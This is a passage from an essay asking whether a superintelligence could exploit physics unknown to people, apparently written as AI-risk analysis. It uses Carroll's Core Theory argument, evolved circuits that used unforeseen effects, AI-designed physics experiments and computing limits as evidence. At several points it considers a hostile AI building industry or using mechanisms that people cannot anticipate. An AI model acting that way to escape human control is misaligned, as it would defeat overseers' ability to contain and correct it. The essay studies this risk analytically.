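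The alchemist would need to concentrate the energy from over a million chemical reactions on one nucleus. A kilogram of explosive releases several million joules, far more than the eight million electronvolts required (about a trillionth of a joule), but that energy is spread over more than 10²⁵ atoms. Heating the lead doesn't help either, because the chance that a particle will have an energy *E* at temperature *T* falls roughly as e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 3,000 kelvin, *kT* is about a quarter of an electronvolt, so the chance that a particle will have eight million electronvolts is a number with some 13 million zeros after the decimal point.

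The alchemist could instead try to pass the protons to another nucleus. But nuclei repel each other, and it takes around ten million electronvolts to push even one proton up against a lead nucleus.

The claim about lead and gold has a possible loophole. A muon is like an electron but about 200 times heavier, and it can pull two hydrogen nuclei so close together that they fuse at room temperature. Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley saw this happen in 1956 and briefly thought they had solved the world's energy problems. But muons last only about two millionths of a second, and making them takes more energy than the fusion has ever returned. If a similar particle lasted and somebody could collect it, some nuclear reactions would be possible on a laboratory bench. The claim therefore relies on the evidence that no such particle is available to collect, as well as on chemistry.

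Physicists can make gold from lead by other means. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, lead nuclei sometimes pass each other at nearly the speed of light without touching, and the electric field of one knocks protons out of the other. *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN=5.02 TeV* (ALICE Collaboration, 2024) reports measurements of how often three protons come out, turning the lead into gold. Between 2015 and 2018, the collider made about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold.

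Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi propose a more productive method, starting from mercury, in *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (2025). A 14-million-electronvolt neutron from a fusion reactor would knock a neutron out of a mercury nucleus, which would then decay into gold. They calculate that a power plant could make about two tonnes of gold a year for each gigawatt of heat it produced. All three work for a fusion company, and the figure comes from a simulation of a plant that nobody has built. Still, the proposal uses only known physics. An AI that wanted gold would not be stuck just because chemistry can't make it, so a limit on one method should not reassure anyone worried about the outcome.

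### Leaving everyday conditions behind

A superintelligence would not have to stay within the conditions that people ordinarily meet. One reader commenting on Carroll's blog post *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* objected that what counts as "everyday life" changes, because future devices might connect exotic phenomena to the fields people can easily observe. Electricity, for example, was once exotic but is now part of everyday life.

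Carroll replies that particles not yet discovered would be of little use for technology. They would either take an accelerator costing billions of dollars to make and then decay almost at once, or interact too weakly for anyone to control. By his account, the pion, discovered in 1947, is the most recently discovered particle that anyone has put to technological use. Later technology, including quantum computing, has relied on cleverer uses of particles and forces already known.

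Neutrinos are an example of how hard it is to use a particle that interacts weakly with matter. In 2012 a team at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, used a neutrino beam to send the word "neutrino" through 240 metres of rock. They needed a powerful accelerator at one end and a detector weighing many tonnes at the other, and the data rate was about a tenth of a bit per second.

But Carroll's reply is partly that useful applications are hard to imagine, and this is where Clarke's failures of imagination occur. Some theories that unify the forces predict magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that a monopole of this kind could make protons decay and release most of their mass as energy, without being used up. Anyone who had a supply could get far more energy from a kilogram of sand than fission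 releases from a kilogram of uranium. Monopoles would be stable and would interact strongly with matter. If they exist, they are absent from everyday life only because they are enormously heavy and extremely rare. The MACRO experiment in Italy searched for them until 2000 and found none, which means that at most a few a year can cross each hectare of ground.

So the argument doesn't show that new particles would be useless to somebody who could obtain them. It does make them very hard to obtain. The electrons in a computer chip cross about one volt and gain about one electronvolt, a hundred billion times less than the energy up to which physicists have tested the Core Theory. A program confined to a computer therefore has almost no prospect of finding new forces in its own circuits. An AI with decades and its own heavy industry could build better accelerators than people have, but someone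 would probably notice the construction. (Cosmic rays already cause more violent collisions than any collider does, a fact that physicists also use to argue that colliders are safe.)

Laboratories can cool gases below any temperature known in nature, and matter behaves strangely at those temperatures, but the energies involved are tiny and well within the Core Theory's range. Any surprises would be undiscovered effects of known laws rather than signs of new forces.

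### What the argument takes for granted

Carroll's first step depends on a result from the physicist Steven Weinberg. In his 1996 talk *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, Weinberg starts from quantum mechanics, relativity, and a form of locality which requires that experiments far apart give unrelated results. He argues that any theory that satisfies these three principles at low energies will very probably look like a quantum field theory at those energies, whatever its underlying form.

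Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because he couldn't prove it, and he listed the gaps. His reasoning treated interactions as small disturbances, so it doesn't cover cases such as physics near a black hole. He did not know how to state a general theorem precisely. He had once hoped to show that the three principles lead to quantum field theory at every energy, but string theory appears to satisfy them without being an ordinary quantum field theory. According to *Unified Yet Non-fundamental* (2026), a history of his ideas, this is why the modern version applies only at low energies. String theory fits that version, and Weinberg knew of no counterexample.

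The lack of a counterexample is reassuring only if theorists have thought of the right alternatives, which Kyle Stanford doubts. But physicists have also tested quantum mechanics and relativity very precisely, and *The "Folk Theorem" on Effective Field Theory* (2017) offers further support from nuclear physics, where calculations based on Weinberg's approach have worked well. *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (2025) notes that an effective field theory depends on which fields and symmetries physicists decide to put into it. Even if the theorem were proved, they would still need experiments to find out whether the list of fields is complete.

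Locality may be the weakest of the assumptions, because physicists have mostly tested it in simple systems. If it holds, an electron in a brain obeys the same equations as an electron in a detector, and a brain can't produce a force that its particles wouldn't produce separately. Carroll admits one could imagine a force that appears when particles form a human brain but not when they form a cantaloupe. As far as he knows, nobody has carefully investigated this possibility.

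In *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), the physicist Don Page takes seriously the possibility that the Core Theory doesn't fully describe conscious beings. Reading Carroll's work made him realize that there is virtually no direct evidence that it does, since hardly anyone does fundamental physics experiments inside them. He suggests that whatever links brain states to experience might depend on many atoms at once and also affect those atoms. If so, signals could cross part of the brain faster than light.

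Page thinks this is improbable, and it would be of little practical use even if true. He estimates that a signal would save between 10 billionths of a billionth of a second and 300 trillionths of a second, while nerve cells take about a thousandth of a second to fire. But his paper shows that some of the confidence in the Core Theory comes from assuming that complicated things obey the same laws as simple ones. That assumption has an excellent record in chemistry, where theorists can calculate the properties of small molecules and compare them with measurements, but nobody can yet do the same for a whole brain.

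Carroll doesn't claim to have proved his conclusion or to understand how the known particles behave in large numbers, and he says that knowing about atoms doesn't help much with psychology or economics. His argument is therefore evidence against new fundamental physics in ordinary conditions, but not against undiscovered effects of the known laws or weaknesses in human minds. Someone who cites it to show that a superintelligence could not surprise people has misread it.

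### Dark matter

Astronomers infer from the motions of stars and galaxies that there is about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter. Most physicists think it consists of particles, but no known particle fits. This is a serious problem for the claim that physics is complete. Carroll doesn't claim this, and he mentions dark matter himself as something that particle physicists don't understand.

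Dark matter remains mysterious because it has been convincingly detected only through its gravity. It is also spread so thinly that, at the density Carroll uses for the Solar System, all the dark matter inside the Earth at any moment would have a mass of a little over half a kilogram. Even an AI that understood dark matter perfectly would need a way to capture or manipulate it, and any interaction with ordinary matter strong enough to make that easy would also have made dark matter easy to detect.

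Most of the matter in the universe is dark matter, which nobody has identified, so it would be foolish to assume that physicists have found every kind of particle. But they have good evidence that any undiscovered particles barely affect ordinary matter under ordinary conditions.

### The silence of the sky

The other standard argument against unknown mechanisms, besides the one about lead and gold, concerns faster-than-light travel. If such travel were possible and took few resources, visitors could have come to Earth from any galaxy, and none seem to have done so. The puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens is called the Fermi paradox, after Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was.

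The absence of alien visitors is puzzling even without faster-than-light travel. A ship moving at one per cent of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in about ten million years, and the galaxy is more than a thousand times older than that. One simple explanation is that civilizations are so rare that ours is the only one in the galaxy. Easy faster-than-light travel would make this explanation less plausible, because it would also have to account for the absence of travellers from hundreds of billions of other galaxies.

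However, civilizations may be rare enough for that too, since nobody knows how likely life is to begin. They may also exist but be hard to notice. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes quiet aliens, which are hard to see, from "grabby" ones, which spread quickly and visibly change whatever they reach. Only the absence of grabby aliens is obvious. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, describes the physicist Paul Davies's speculation that advanced intelligences might live between the stars and use the extreme cold there. They would be hard to spot from Earth. There is also a selection effect. If grabby aliens had taken over the Earth long ago, people would probably never have evolved to ask where they are, so anyone who asks is likely to live somewhere they haven't reached.

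Seeing no aliens is only weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of seeing no aliens if such travel is impossible, and a 50 per cent chance if it is possible and easy. Someone who initially gave such travel a 1 in 1,000 chance should then lower that to about 1 in 1,800 after seeing none. Relativity is a much stronger reason to doubt that such travel is possible.

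The silence is also evidence only about discoveries that would spread across space and be visible from far away. An unknown effect that worked only across a room would not change how the sky looks.

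## Undiscovered effects within known physics

Carroll's argument about unknown forces still allows for many undiscovered effects of the known laws. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1929 that physicists already knew the laws behind most of physics and all of chemistry, but that applying them exactly led to equations much too complicated to solve.

The equations become unmanageable because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. An electron behaves like a tiny magnet that can point up or down, so two electrons have four possible arrangements and three have eight. A quantum state can combine all the arrangements, so a complete description of *N* electrons needs 2ᴺ numbers, one for each arrangement. Even 300 electrons, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁹ in a grain of salt, would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable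 universe.

A superintelligence would face the same problem. The physicists Robert Laughlin and David Pines argued in 2000 that no computer would ever solve it by brute force. A quantum computer could represent such a state directly, but theorists don't expect it to find the lowest-energy state of every possible material in a reasonable time.

Physicists use approximations that leave out most of the possibilities. These work well for many materials but badly for others, especially those whose electrons strongly affect one another. McKenzie (2025) stresses in *Emergence* that a whole can have properties its parts lack. Graphite and diamond both consist of carbon atoms, but graphite is soft and black while diamond is hard and transparent. Someone who knew everything about a single carbon atom would still have to work out what large numbers of them do together.

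### Superconductors that nobody predicted

In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that mercury loses all its electrical resistance at about 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero). Physicists could not explain this until 1957, when John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer showed how vibrations in a crystal can bind electrons into pairs that move without resistance. By 1973 the highest known superconducting temperature was about 23 kelvin, and many physicists thought the limit was around 30 kelvin. Bernd Matthias, who had discovered hundreds of superconductors, is said to have advised people looking for more to avoid oxides, magnetism and insulators.

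In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 35 kelvin in an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper. Without the barium, the material is a magnetic insulator, so the discovery went against all of Matthias's advice about materials. Within a year other researchers had found a copper oxide that superconducts at 93 kelvin, warm enough to cool with liquid nitrogen.

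No law of physics ruled out a 93-kelvin superconductor, and the electrons in copper oxides obey the same quantum mechanics as the electrons in mercury. But in 1985 many specialists would have called such a superconductor impossible, or at least very unlikely, because they would have relied on experience with one mechanism and one range of materials.

Forty years later, physicists still have no agreed theory of how the copper oxides do it. Many suspect that magnetic interactions bind the electrons together. Much of the theoretical work uses the Hubbard model, which reduces the material to electrons on a grid:

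*H* = −*t* Σ (*c*†ᵢσ *c*ⱼσ + *c*†ⱼσ *c*ᵢσ) + *U* Σ *n*ᵢ↑ *n*ᵢ↓

*H* is the energy. The first sum covers electrons hopping between neighbouring sites *i* and *j*, and *t* sets how readily they hop. The second adds an energy *U* for each site that holds two electrons. The model fits on one line, but nobody has solved it exactly for a two-dimensional grid, and theorists still argue about when it superconducts.

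Physicists sometimes predict an effect by calculation before anyone observes it. In 2017 theorists predicted that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen would superconduct near room temperature under very high pressure. By 2019 experimenters had observed it superconducting at about 250 kelvin and 1.7 million atmospheres. The electrons in this compound pair up through vibrations, as they do in mercury, and the usual approximations describe that mechanism well. So an AI could probably find some undiscovered effects by thinking and calculating, but would have to look for others in the laboratory, as Bednorz and Müller did.

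### Circuits that nobody designed

Automated searches have already used effects that the people running them did not expect. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, tried to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. He used a chip that software could rewire, and limited the circuit to 100 of the chip's logic cells and no clock. His program began with 50 random configurations, loaded each one into the real chip, played it the tones and scored its output. It then bred a new generation by mixing the better configurations and making random changes. After a few thousand generations, one circuit could tell the tones apart almost perfectly.

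The task is difficult because each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the tone. When Thompson held individual cells at a fixed value to see which ones mattered, he found that a few affected the output even though no wiring connected them to it. He suggested they acted through the power supply or through stray electromagnetic fields. The circuit worked over a range of only about 10 degrees Celsius, and it did worse when he loaded it into another part of the same chip.

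Electrical engineers knew about stray interactions between components and designed circuits to suppress them. Thompson's circuit violated no known law of physics, but an engineer who saw the layout beforehand, with no clock and with working parts attached to nothing, would have had good reason to expect it to fail. The circuit is therefore a small real example of strong cognitive uncontainability. It also shows that finding such a mechanism doesn't require a superior mind, since Thompson's program worked by trial and error, without any knowledge of electronics.

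Jon Bird and Paul Layzell ran a similar search in 2002 with a board on which software could connect transistors in different ways. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, so they rewarded circuits whose output rose and fell at the right rate. One successful circuit turned out to be a radio receiver that picked up an oscillation instead of producing its own. Tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the transistors amplified signals from nearby computers.

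Radio was a century old by then, and Bird and Layzell recognized it once they looked, but they had not thought of it as a way to score well on their test. They found it interesting that the search had produced a sensor even though they had not given it any.

### Designs found in simulation

Thompson's program tested real hardware, so it could use any effect the hardware produced, including ones that nobody would have put into a simulation. A search inside a simulation can use only the physics that programmers wrote into it, but it can still combine that physics in ways that specialists find bizarre.

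A gravitational-wave detector sends laser light down two long arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which alters how the returning light recombines. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) estimate that ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, each with its own settings to adjust.

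They made this search manageable by simulating a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors. Each mirror could be anything from almost perfectly reflective to almost perfectly transparent, and a mirror at the transparent end has almost no effect on the light. Their program could therefore change the detector's layout gradually by adjusting numbers, and keep the changes that made the detector more sensitive. It ran a thousand such optimizations in parallel, starting from random settings or earlier solutions, and used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

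The search produced more than 50 designs that outperform LIGO Voyager, a planned successor to today's American detectors. Krenn and colleagues had first tuned Voyager's own settings for each type of signal, so the gains had to come from better layouts. The best design for studying the aftermath of colliding neutron stars was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it might record about 69 times as many events.

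Many of the designs shine lasers into the arms from the side, which lets them use weaker lasers. One bounces light between mirrors that weigh only 10 grams, so the light can move them. In the simulation, this amplified the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Krenn and colleagues call it a new generalization of the optical spring, a known effect.

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari, who led the team optimizing the LIGO detectors in the mid-2000s, says he would have called one of the AI's designs ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. His team took months to understand it. The design sent light around an extra three-kilometre loop before measuring it, probably to reduce quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier. Nobody had pursued that method experimentally, though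 thousands of people had worked on LIGO.

Nobody has built these detectors, and a simulation can be wrong. When Krenn and colleagues checked sensitivity at too few frequencies, the program produced designs that worked at those frequencies and hardly any others. Some of the simplified designs also had far too much thermal noise, so the team had to optimize them again with longer light paths. A superintelligence that relied on simulations would have to find such errors too.

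Krenn's group has a better-tested example from quantum optics. Two entangled photons share a single quantum state, even when they are far apart. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues proposed a way to entangle two photons that had never met, by starting with two entangled pairs and measuring one photon from each. Quanta Magazine describes how Krenn's student Soren Arlt later used a program to look for the best way to do this. The program found a simpler arrangement that looked nothing like Zeilinger's, and Krenn was convinced it must be wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work. In December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built it and that it worked.

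In this case Krenn, a leading specialist, saw the plan and expected it to fail. He knew the relevant physics and lacked only a calculation. The extra facts that make a strategy uncontainable can therefore follow from things the observer already knows. But some mathematics was enough to change Krenn's mind, so this kind of uncontainability may not last long.

### Patterns in data

Researchers also search existing measurements for undiscovered effects. A dusty plasma, like those found in Saturn's rings, is an electrically charged gas containing specks of solid matter. In *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) tracked 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in an argon plasma. They trained three neural networks on the spheres' paths, one each for the forces between spheres, the forces from their surroundings and the drag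 of the gas. Together the networks accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the spheres' acceleration, including in data not used for training.

When one sphere floated slightly higher than its neighbour, one of them could exert about twice as much force on the other as it received in return. Newton's third law still holds because the plasma takes up the difference. Ions stream downwards past each sphere and leave a positively charged wake beneath it, which attracts the sphere below. The experiment confirmed what theorists had predicted.

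The charge on the spheres was more surprising. In the standard simple theory, charge grows as the cube root of mass, so a sphere with eight times the mass should carry twice the charge. Yu and colleagues found that charge grew as mass to a power between 0.30 and 0.80, depending on the gas pressure. At 0.80, the heavier sphere would carry about five times the charge. The team does not know why the power was larger than a third at some pressures. Collisions between ions and gas atoms, the obvious explanation, should have made it smaller. To check their method, they ran it on simulated spheres that obeyed the cube-root rule, and it recovered the rule.

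They also found that the distance over which the force fades varied almost threefold between pairs and was greater for larger spheres. Theorists usually assume that this distance depends only on the plasma, although an earlier experiment had found a similar dependence on size. Specialists would probably not have called either result impossible, because they knew the standard theory ignores collisions. The results involve ordinary electric forces in a complicated setting, so they are not evidence of a new fundamental force.

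The most disputed recent case is from biology. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in large viruses that infect bacteria. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes how copies of Claude searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 copies worked for 21 hours and narrowed the candidates to 20. One copy found that the gene for an odd reverse transcriptase sat beside a long series of repeated DNA sequences. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

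Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction, though people carried out the laboratory experiments. Yoon and colleagues also report that bacteria infected with one of these viruses produce large amounts of RNA from the repeats. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen who had been sharing his group's research with Claude, said that the group had already found the same thing, The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the story, Mestre says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA more than a year before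 the announcement. They did this, he says, by analysing data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says Claude tracked down by itself. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and papers to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

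The evidence reported so far does not settle whether Claude benefited from Mestre's work. Either way, if his account of the past four years is right, biologists could find the system without an AI discovering it for them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system. Biologists expect DNA databases to contain many systems that nobody has examined. According to Anthropic, Claude's contribution was speed, because an expert would have needed weeks or months to do the same search.

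Specialists had a better reason for doubt in another biological case. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research centre in California, used an AI model to write complete genomes for viruses related to ΦX174, which infects bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. One used a DNA-packaging protein from a distant relative, although earlier researchers had tried and failed to put that protein into ΦX174. Other changes in the new genome presumably made the difference. According to Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages*, people could not have designed some of the viruses by reasoning. That may be true of present methods, but most of the AI's own designs failed, and the researchers had to make them all to find out which worked.

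### Whether people could always understand

Krenn found his explanation quickly, and Adhikari's team found theirs within months. Some people suspect that a superintelligence could use effects that nobody would ever understand, even after watching them work. Deutsch thinks this is impossible because, as he argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), people are "universal explainers" who can in principle understand anything that anyone can.

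Deutsch's argument starts from the fact that a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He holds that thinking is a kind of computation, so an AI's thoughts could differ from ours only in speed and the memory they need. People can make up for both with writing, machines and one another's help. He adds that if part of the world were beyond explanation, it would affect the rest of the world in ways nobody could explain either. He thinks believing in such a place is much the same as believing in the supernatural.

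The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys cannot grasp the idea of an electron, for example, and McGinn sees no reason why human minds should be free of such limits. He thinks people probably cannot grasp what links the brain to consciousness, because introspection shows us only consciousness and the senses show us only the brain. McGinn doesn't regard the link as supernatural, and he thinks another kind of mind might understand it easily.

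Both arguments have a weak point. Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn that monkeys cannot even understand questions about electrons, whereas people can understand the questions McGinn thinks they cannot answer. McGinn can reply that being able to ask a question does not guarantee having the concepts for its answer. One objection to Deutsch is that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. Someone could work through every step of an AI's reasoning on paper without understanding it. An explanation might also be too long for anyone to hold enough of it in mind to see why it was true.

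Designs that work before anyone can explain them are a modest test of the two views, and most favour Deutsch. Scientific American reports that Krenn and his colleagues needed days or even weeks to understand the designs MELVIN produced. MELVIN was an early program of his for planning quantum experiments. Once they understood one solution, they could immediately generalize it. They could understand the output of its successor, THESEUS, almost at once, so better tools had made the explanations easier to find.

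But people understand only some of the designs. Krenn and colleagues simplified three of their more than 50 detectors by hand to explain them. Their simplified neutron-star detector is half as sensitive as the original. Their explanation covers the simplified version, so it may leave out whatever made the original more sensitive.

Thompson's circuit is harder to explain. He and Layzell reported in 1999 that they understood most of it but could not explain one part. The circuit appeared to be completely inactive during each pulse of the tone, yet within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended, it behaved differently depending on how long the pulse had been. Something in the chip must have been timing the pulse, but they could not find it. This is weak evidence for McGinn's view, because a few researchers' failure to explain one obsolete chip does not show that nobody could.

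High-temperature superconductivity is a tougher test, since thousands of physicists have worked on it and there is still no agreed theory after forty years. But superconductivity in mercury took forty-six years to explain. McGinn's view is hard to test because a problem that human minds can never solve would look, to the people working on it, just like one they haven't solved yet. The designs that people have explained so far don't refute him either, because they all involved physics for which people already had the concepts. A superintelligence might invent new concepts, and no existing example shows how well people would follow them.

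How long an explanation takes may matter more to the risk from a superintelligence than whether one is possible. Adhikari's team could spend months on a design because the detector wasn't doing anything in the meantime. People facing a hostile AI might not have months, but they would not always need an explanation to protect themselves. Once people have seen that something works, it is no longer an unknown mechanism, even if nobody can explain it. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice against scurvy throughout the fleet in 1795, more than a century before anyone isolated vitamin C.

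## What physical limits exclude and what they leave open

Some physical limits, like the conservation of energy, hold for every possible machine, so people can apply them to a superintelligence without guessing how it would work. Four of them apply to any computer:

| Limit | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | *t* ≥ *d*/*c* | A signal needs at least 67 thousandths of a second to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side |
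| Landauer's minimum | *Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2 | Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin (27 degrees Celsius) releases at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat |
| Bremermann's limit | rate ≤ *mc*²/*h* | One kilogram can process at most 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second |
| Bekenstein bound | *I* ≤ 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) | One kilogram inside a ball of radius 10 centimetres can hold at most 2.6 × 10⁴² bits |

Here *d* is distance, *c* is the speed of light, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature above absolute zero, *m* is the machine's mass and *h* is Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. In the Bekenstein bound, *ħ* is *h*/2π, *R* is the radius of a ball that encloses the machine, and *E* is the machine's total energy, including *mc*².

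The speed of light limits a fast machine more than a slow one. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, note that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. If an AI thought 10,000 times faster than a human, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, a message sent at the speed of light would seem to it to take about 11 minutes to reach the other side of the Earth.

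In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum energy needed to erase information. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1. This halves the number of states the cell could be in, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much disorder as the cell loses to appear somewhere else, as heat. In 2012 experimenters in Lyon tested this with a microscopic glass bead that a laser held in one of two positions. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the heat came to Landauer's minimum.

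Hans Bremermann's 1962 limit on how fast a given mass can compute combines *E* = *mc*² with the quantum rule that a system with more energy can change faster. A machine could reach the limit only by using its entire mass as energy for computing. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram laptop that did this would have a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees.

Jacob Bekenstein derived his bound in 1981 by imagining an object dropped into a black hole. If the object held more information than the bound allows, total disorder would fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The bound is very high. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates the world's data in 2024 at up to 2 × 10²³ bytes, and the one-kilogram ball could hold over a billion billion times as much.

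### How far today's chips are from Landauer's minimum

NVIDIA has published specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin chips. At its peak, the site would carry out 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, using about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 200 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. With 4-bit numbers, the site would be faster and the ratio would fall to about 17 million.

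Both ratios assume that the chips run at their peak rate. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) points out that a manufacturer's peak figure is only an upper limit on what a program can achieve. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports that clusters of AI chips typically reach 45 to 55 per cent of their theoretical speed. If they drew the same power as at peak speed, each operation would use roughly twice as much energy.

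The ratios also overstate the gap because they compare a whole arithmetic operation with the erasure of a single bit. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a very efficient chip must switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. If every switch erases one bit, the gap shrinks from 17 million to between 6,000 and 600,000. *Photons = Tokens* gives a similar range for a single logic gate, but a gap of at least 10¹⁹ for producing one token, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes at each step. A quoted gap therefore means little unless the writer says which operation it covers.

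However one counts, Landauer's minimum won't restrict chips of the present kind, because they will reach other limits first. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to hold a bit reliably despite thermal noise, and the chip also uses energy to charge the wires between transistors. Ho and colleagues give even odds that such chips will stop improving once they are about 200 times as efficient as the H100. The efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and at that rate a 200-fold gain takes about 16 years.

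The human brain suggests that AI hardware could become much more energy-efficient. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Sharma cites estimates that it performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Per joule, that is 50 to 5,000 times as many as he considers realistic for AI hardware in 2026. The comparison is rough because nobody agrees on what counts as an operation in a brain. Sharma calculates that even at AI hardware's current efficiency, the world's energy supply could run the equivalent of 100 million to 10 billion brains.

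### Limits that depend on an assumption

Landauer's minimum is the least energy needed to erase information, though people often treat it as the least energy needed to compute. An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so nobody can work out the input from a 0, and the gate has discarded information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a paper on chips for robots, notes that the minimum falls to zero for a step that preserves information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run in such steps, using extra time or memory. Ho and colleagues stress that the 200-fold estimate for present-day chips leaves out reversible logic.

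Bremermann's limit rests on the less obvious assumption that each step of a computation changes the system to a completely distinguishable state. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with a given energy can make such a change. But in 2017 the physicist Stephen Jordan described theoretical quantum computers whose speed could grow without limit while their energy stayed fixed. He concluded that energy alone does not bound the speed of computing, and that one must also consider how densely a machine can store information and how quickly it can move that information.

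Relativity's speed-of-light limit and the Bekenstein bound are firmer. Bekenstein's original argument relied on black holes, but Horacio Casini proved a version of the bound from quantum field theory in 2008. Erasing a bit with less energy than Landauer's minimum would violate the second law of thermodynamics. As with older claims of impossibility, a limit that rests on a well-tested law will probably hold, but a different design might get around a limit that rests on an assumption.

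### How microscopes got past Abbe's limit

In 1873 Ernst Abbe calculated the smallest distance at which a light microscope can separate two points:

*d* = *λ*/(2*n* sin *θ*)

*λ* is the wavelength of the light, *n* measures how strongly the material between the lens and the specimen bends light, and *θ* is half the angle of the cone of light the lens collects. For green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and a very good lens, *n* sin *θ* is about 1.4, so *d* is about 180 nanometres. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, is only about 25 nanometres across, so two of them side by side look like one blur.

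Biologists often attach fluorescent dyes to the parts of a cell they want to see. In 1994 Stefan Hell proposed a way to use such dyes to see finer detail. One laser beam excites the dye molecules in a spot about 180 nanometres wide. A second beam, shaped like a ring, makes the molecules around the edge give up their energy early, at a wavelength that a filter can block. Only the molecules near the centre then glow normally, and the width of the glowing region is roughly

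*d* = *λ*/(2*n* sin *θ* √(1 + *I*/*I*ₛ))

where *I* is the strength of the ring-shaped beam and *I*ₛ depends on the dye. If *I* is 100 times *I*ₛ, the region is about 18 nanometres wide. The microscope scans this small spot across the specimen to build up a picture.

Eric Betzig and his colleagues used another method in 2006. They made only a few scattered molecules glow at a time, so that the blurs did not overlap, and found the centre of each blur. With *N* photons from one molecule, the error in locating its centre is about the width of the blur divided by √*N*. For 400 photons, that is about 9 nanometres. They repeated this thousands of times and plotted all the centres on one picture. Hell and Betzig shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with William Moerner, who had first detected single molecules by their absorption of light.

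Abbe's formula limits how well a lens can separate neighbouring points that shine at the same time. Hell and Betzig avoided this limit by keeping one molecule dark while its neighbour shone. Neither method breaks a law of optics, and each molecule still produces a blur about 180 nanometres wide. An expert in 1900 who said that light could never show details of 20 nanometres would have been right about lenses, but would have overlooked that dye molecules can be switched on and off.

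### Why the limits don't settle particular feats

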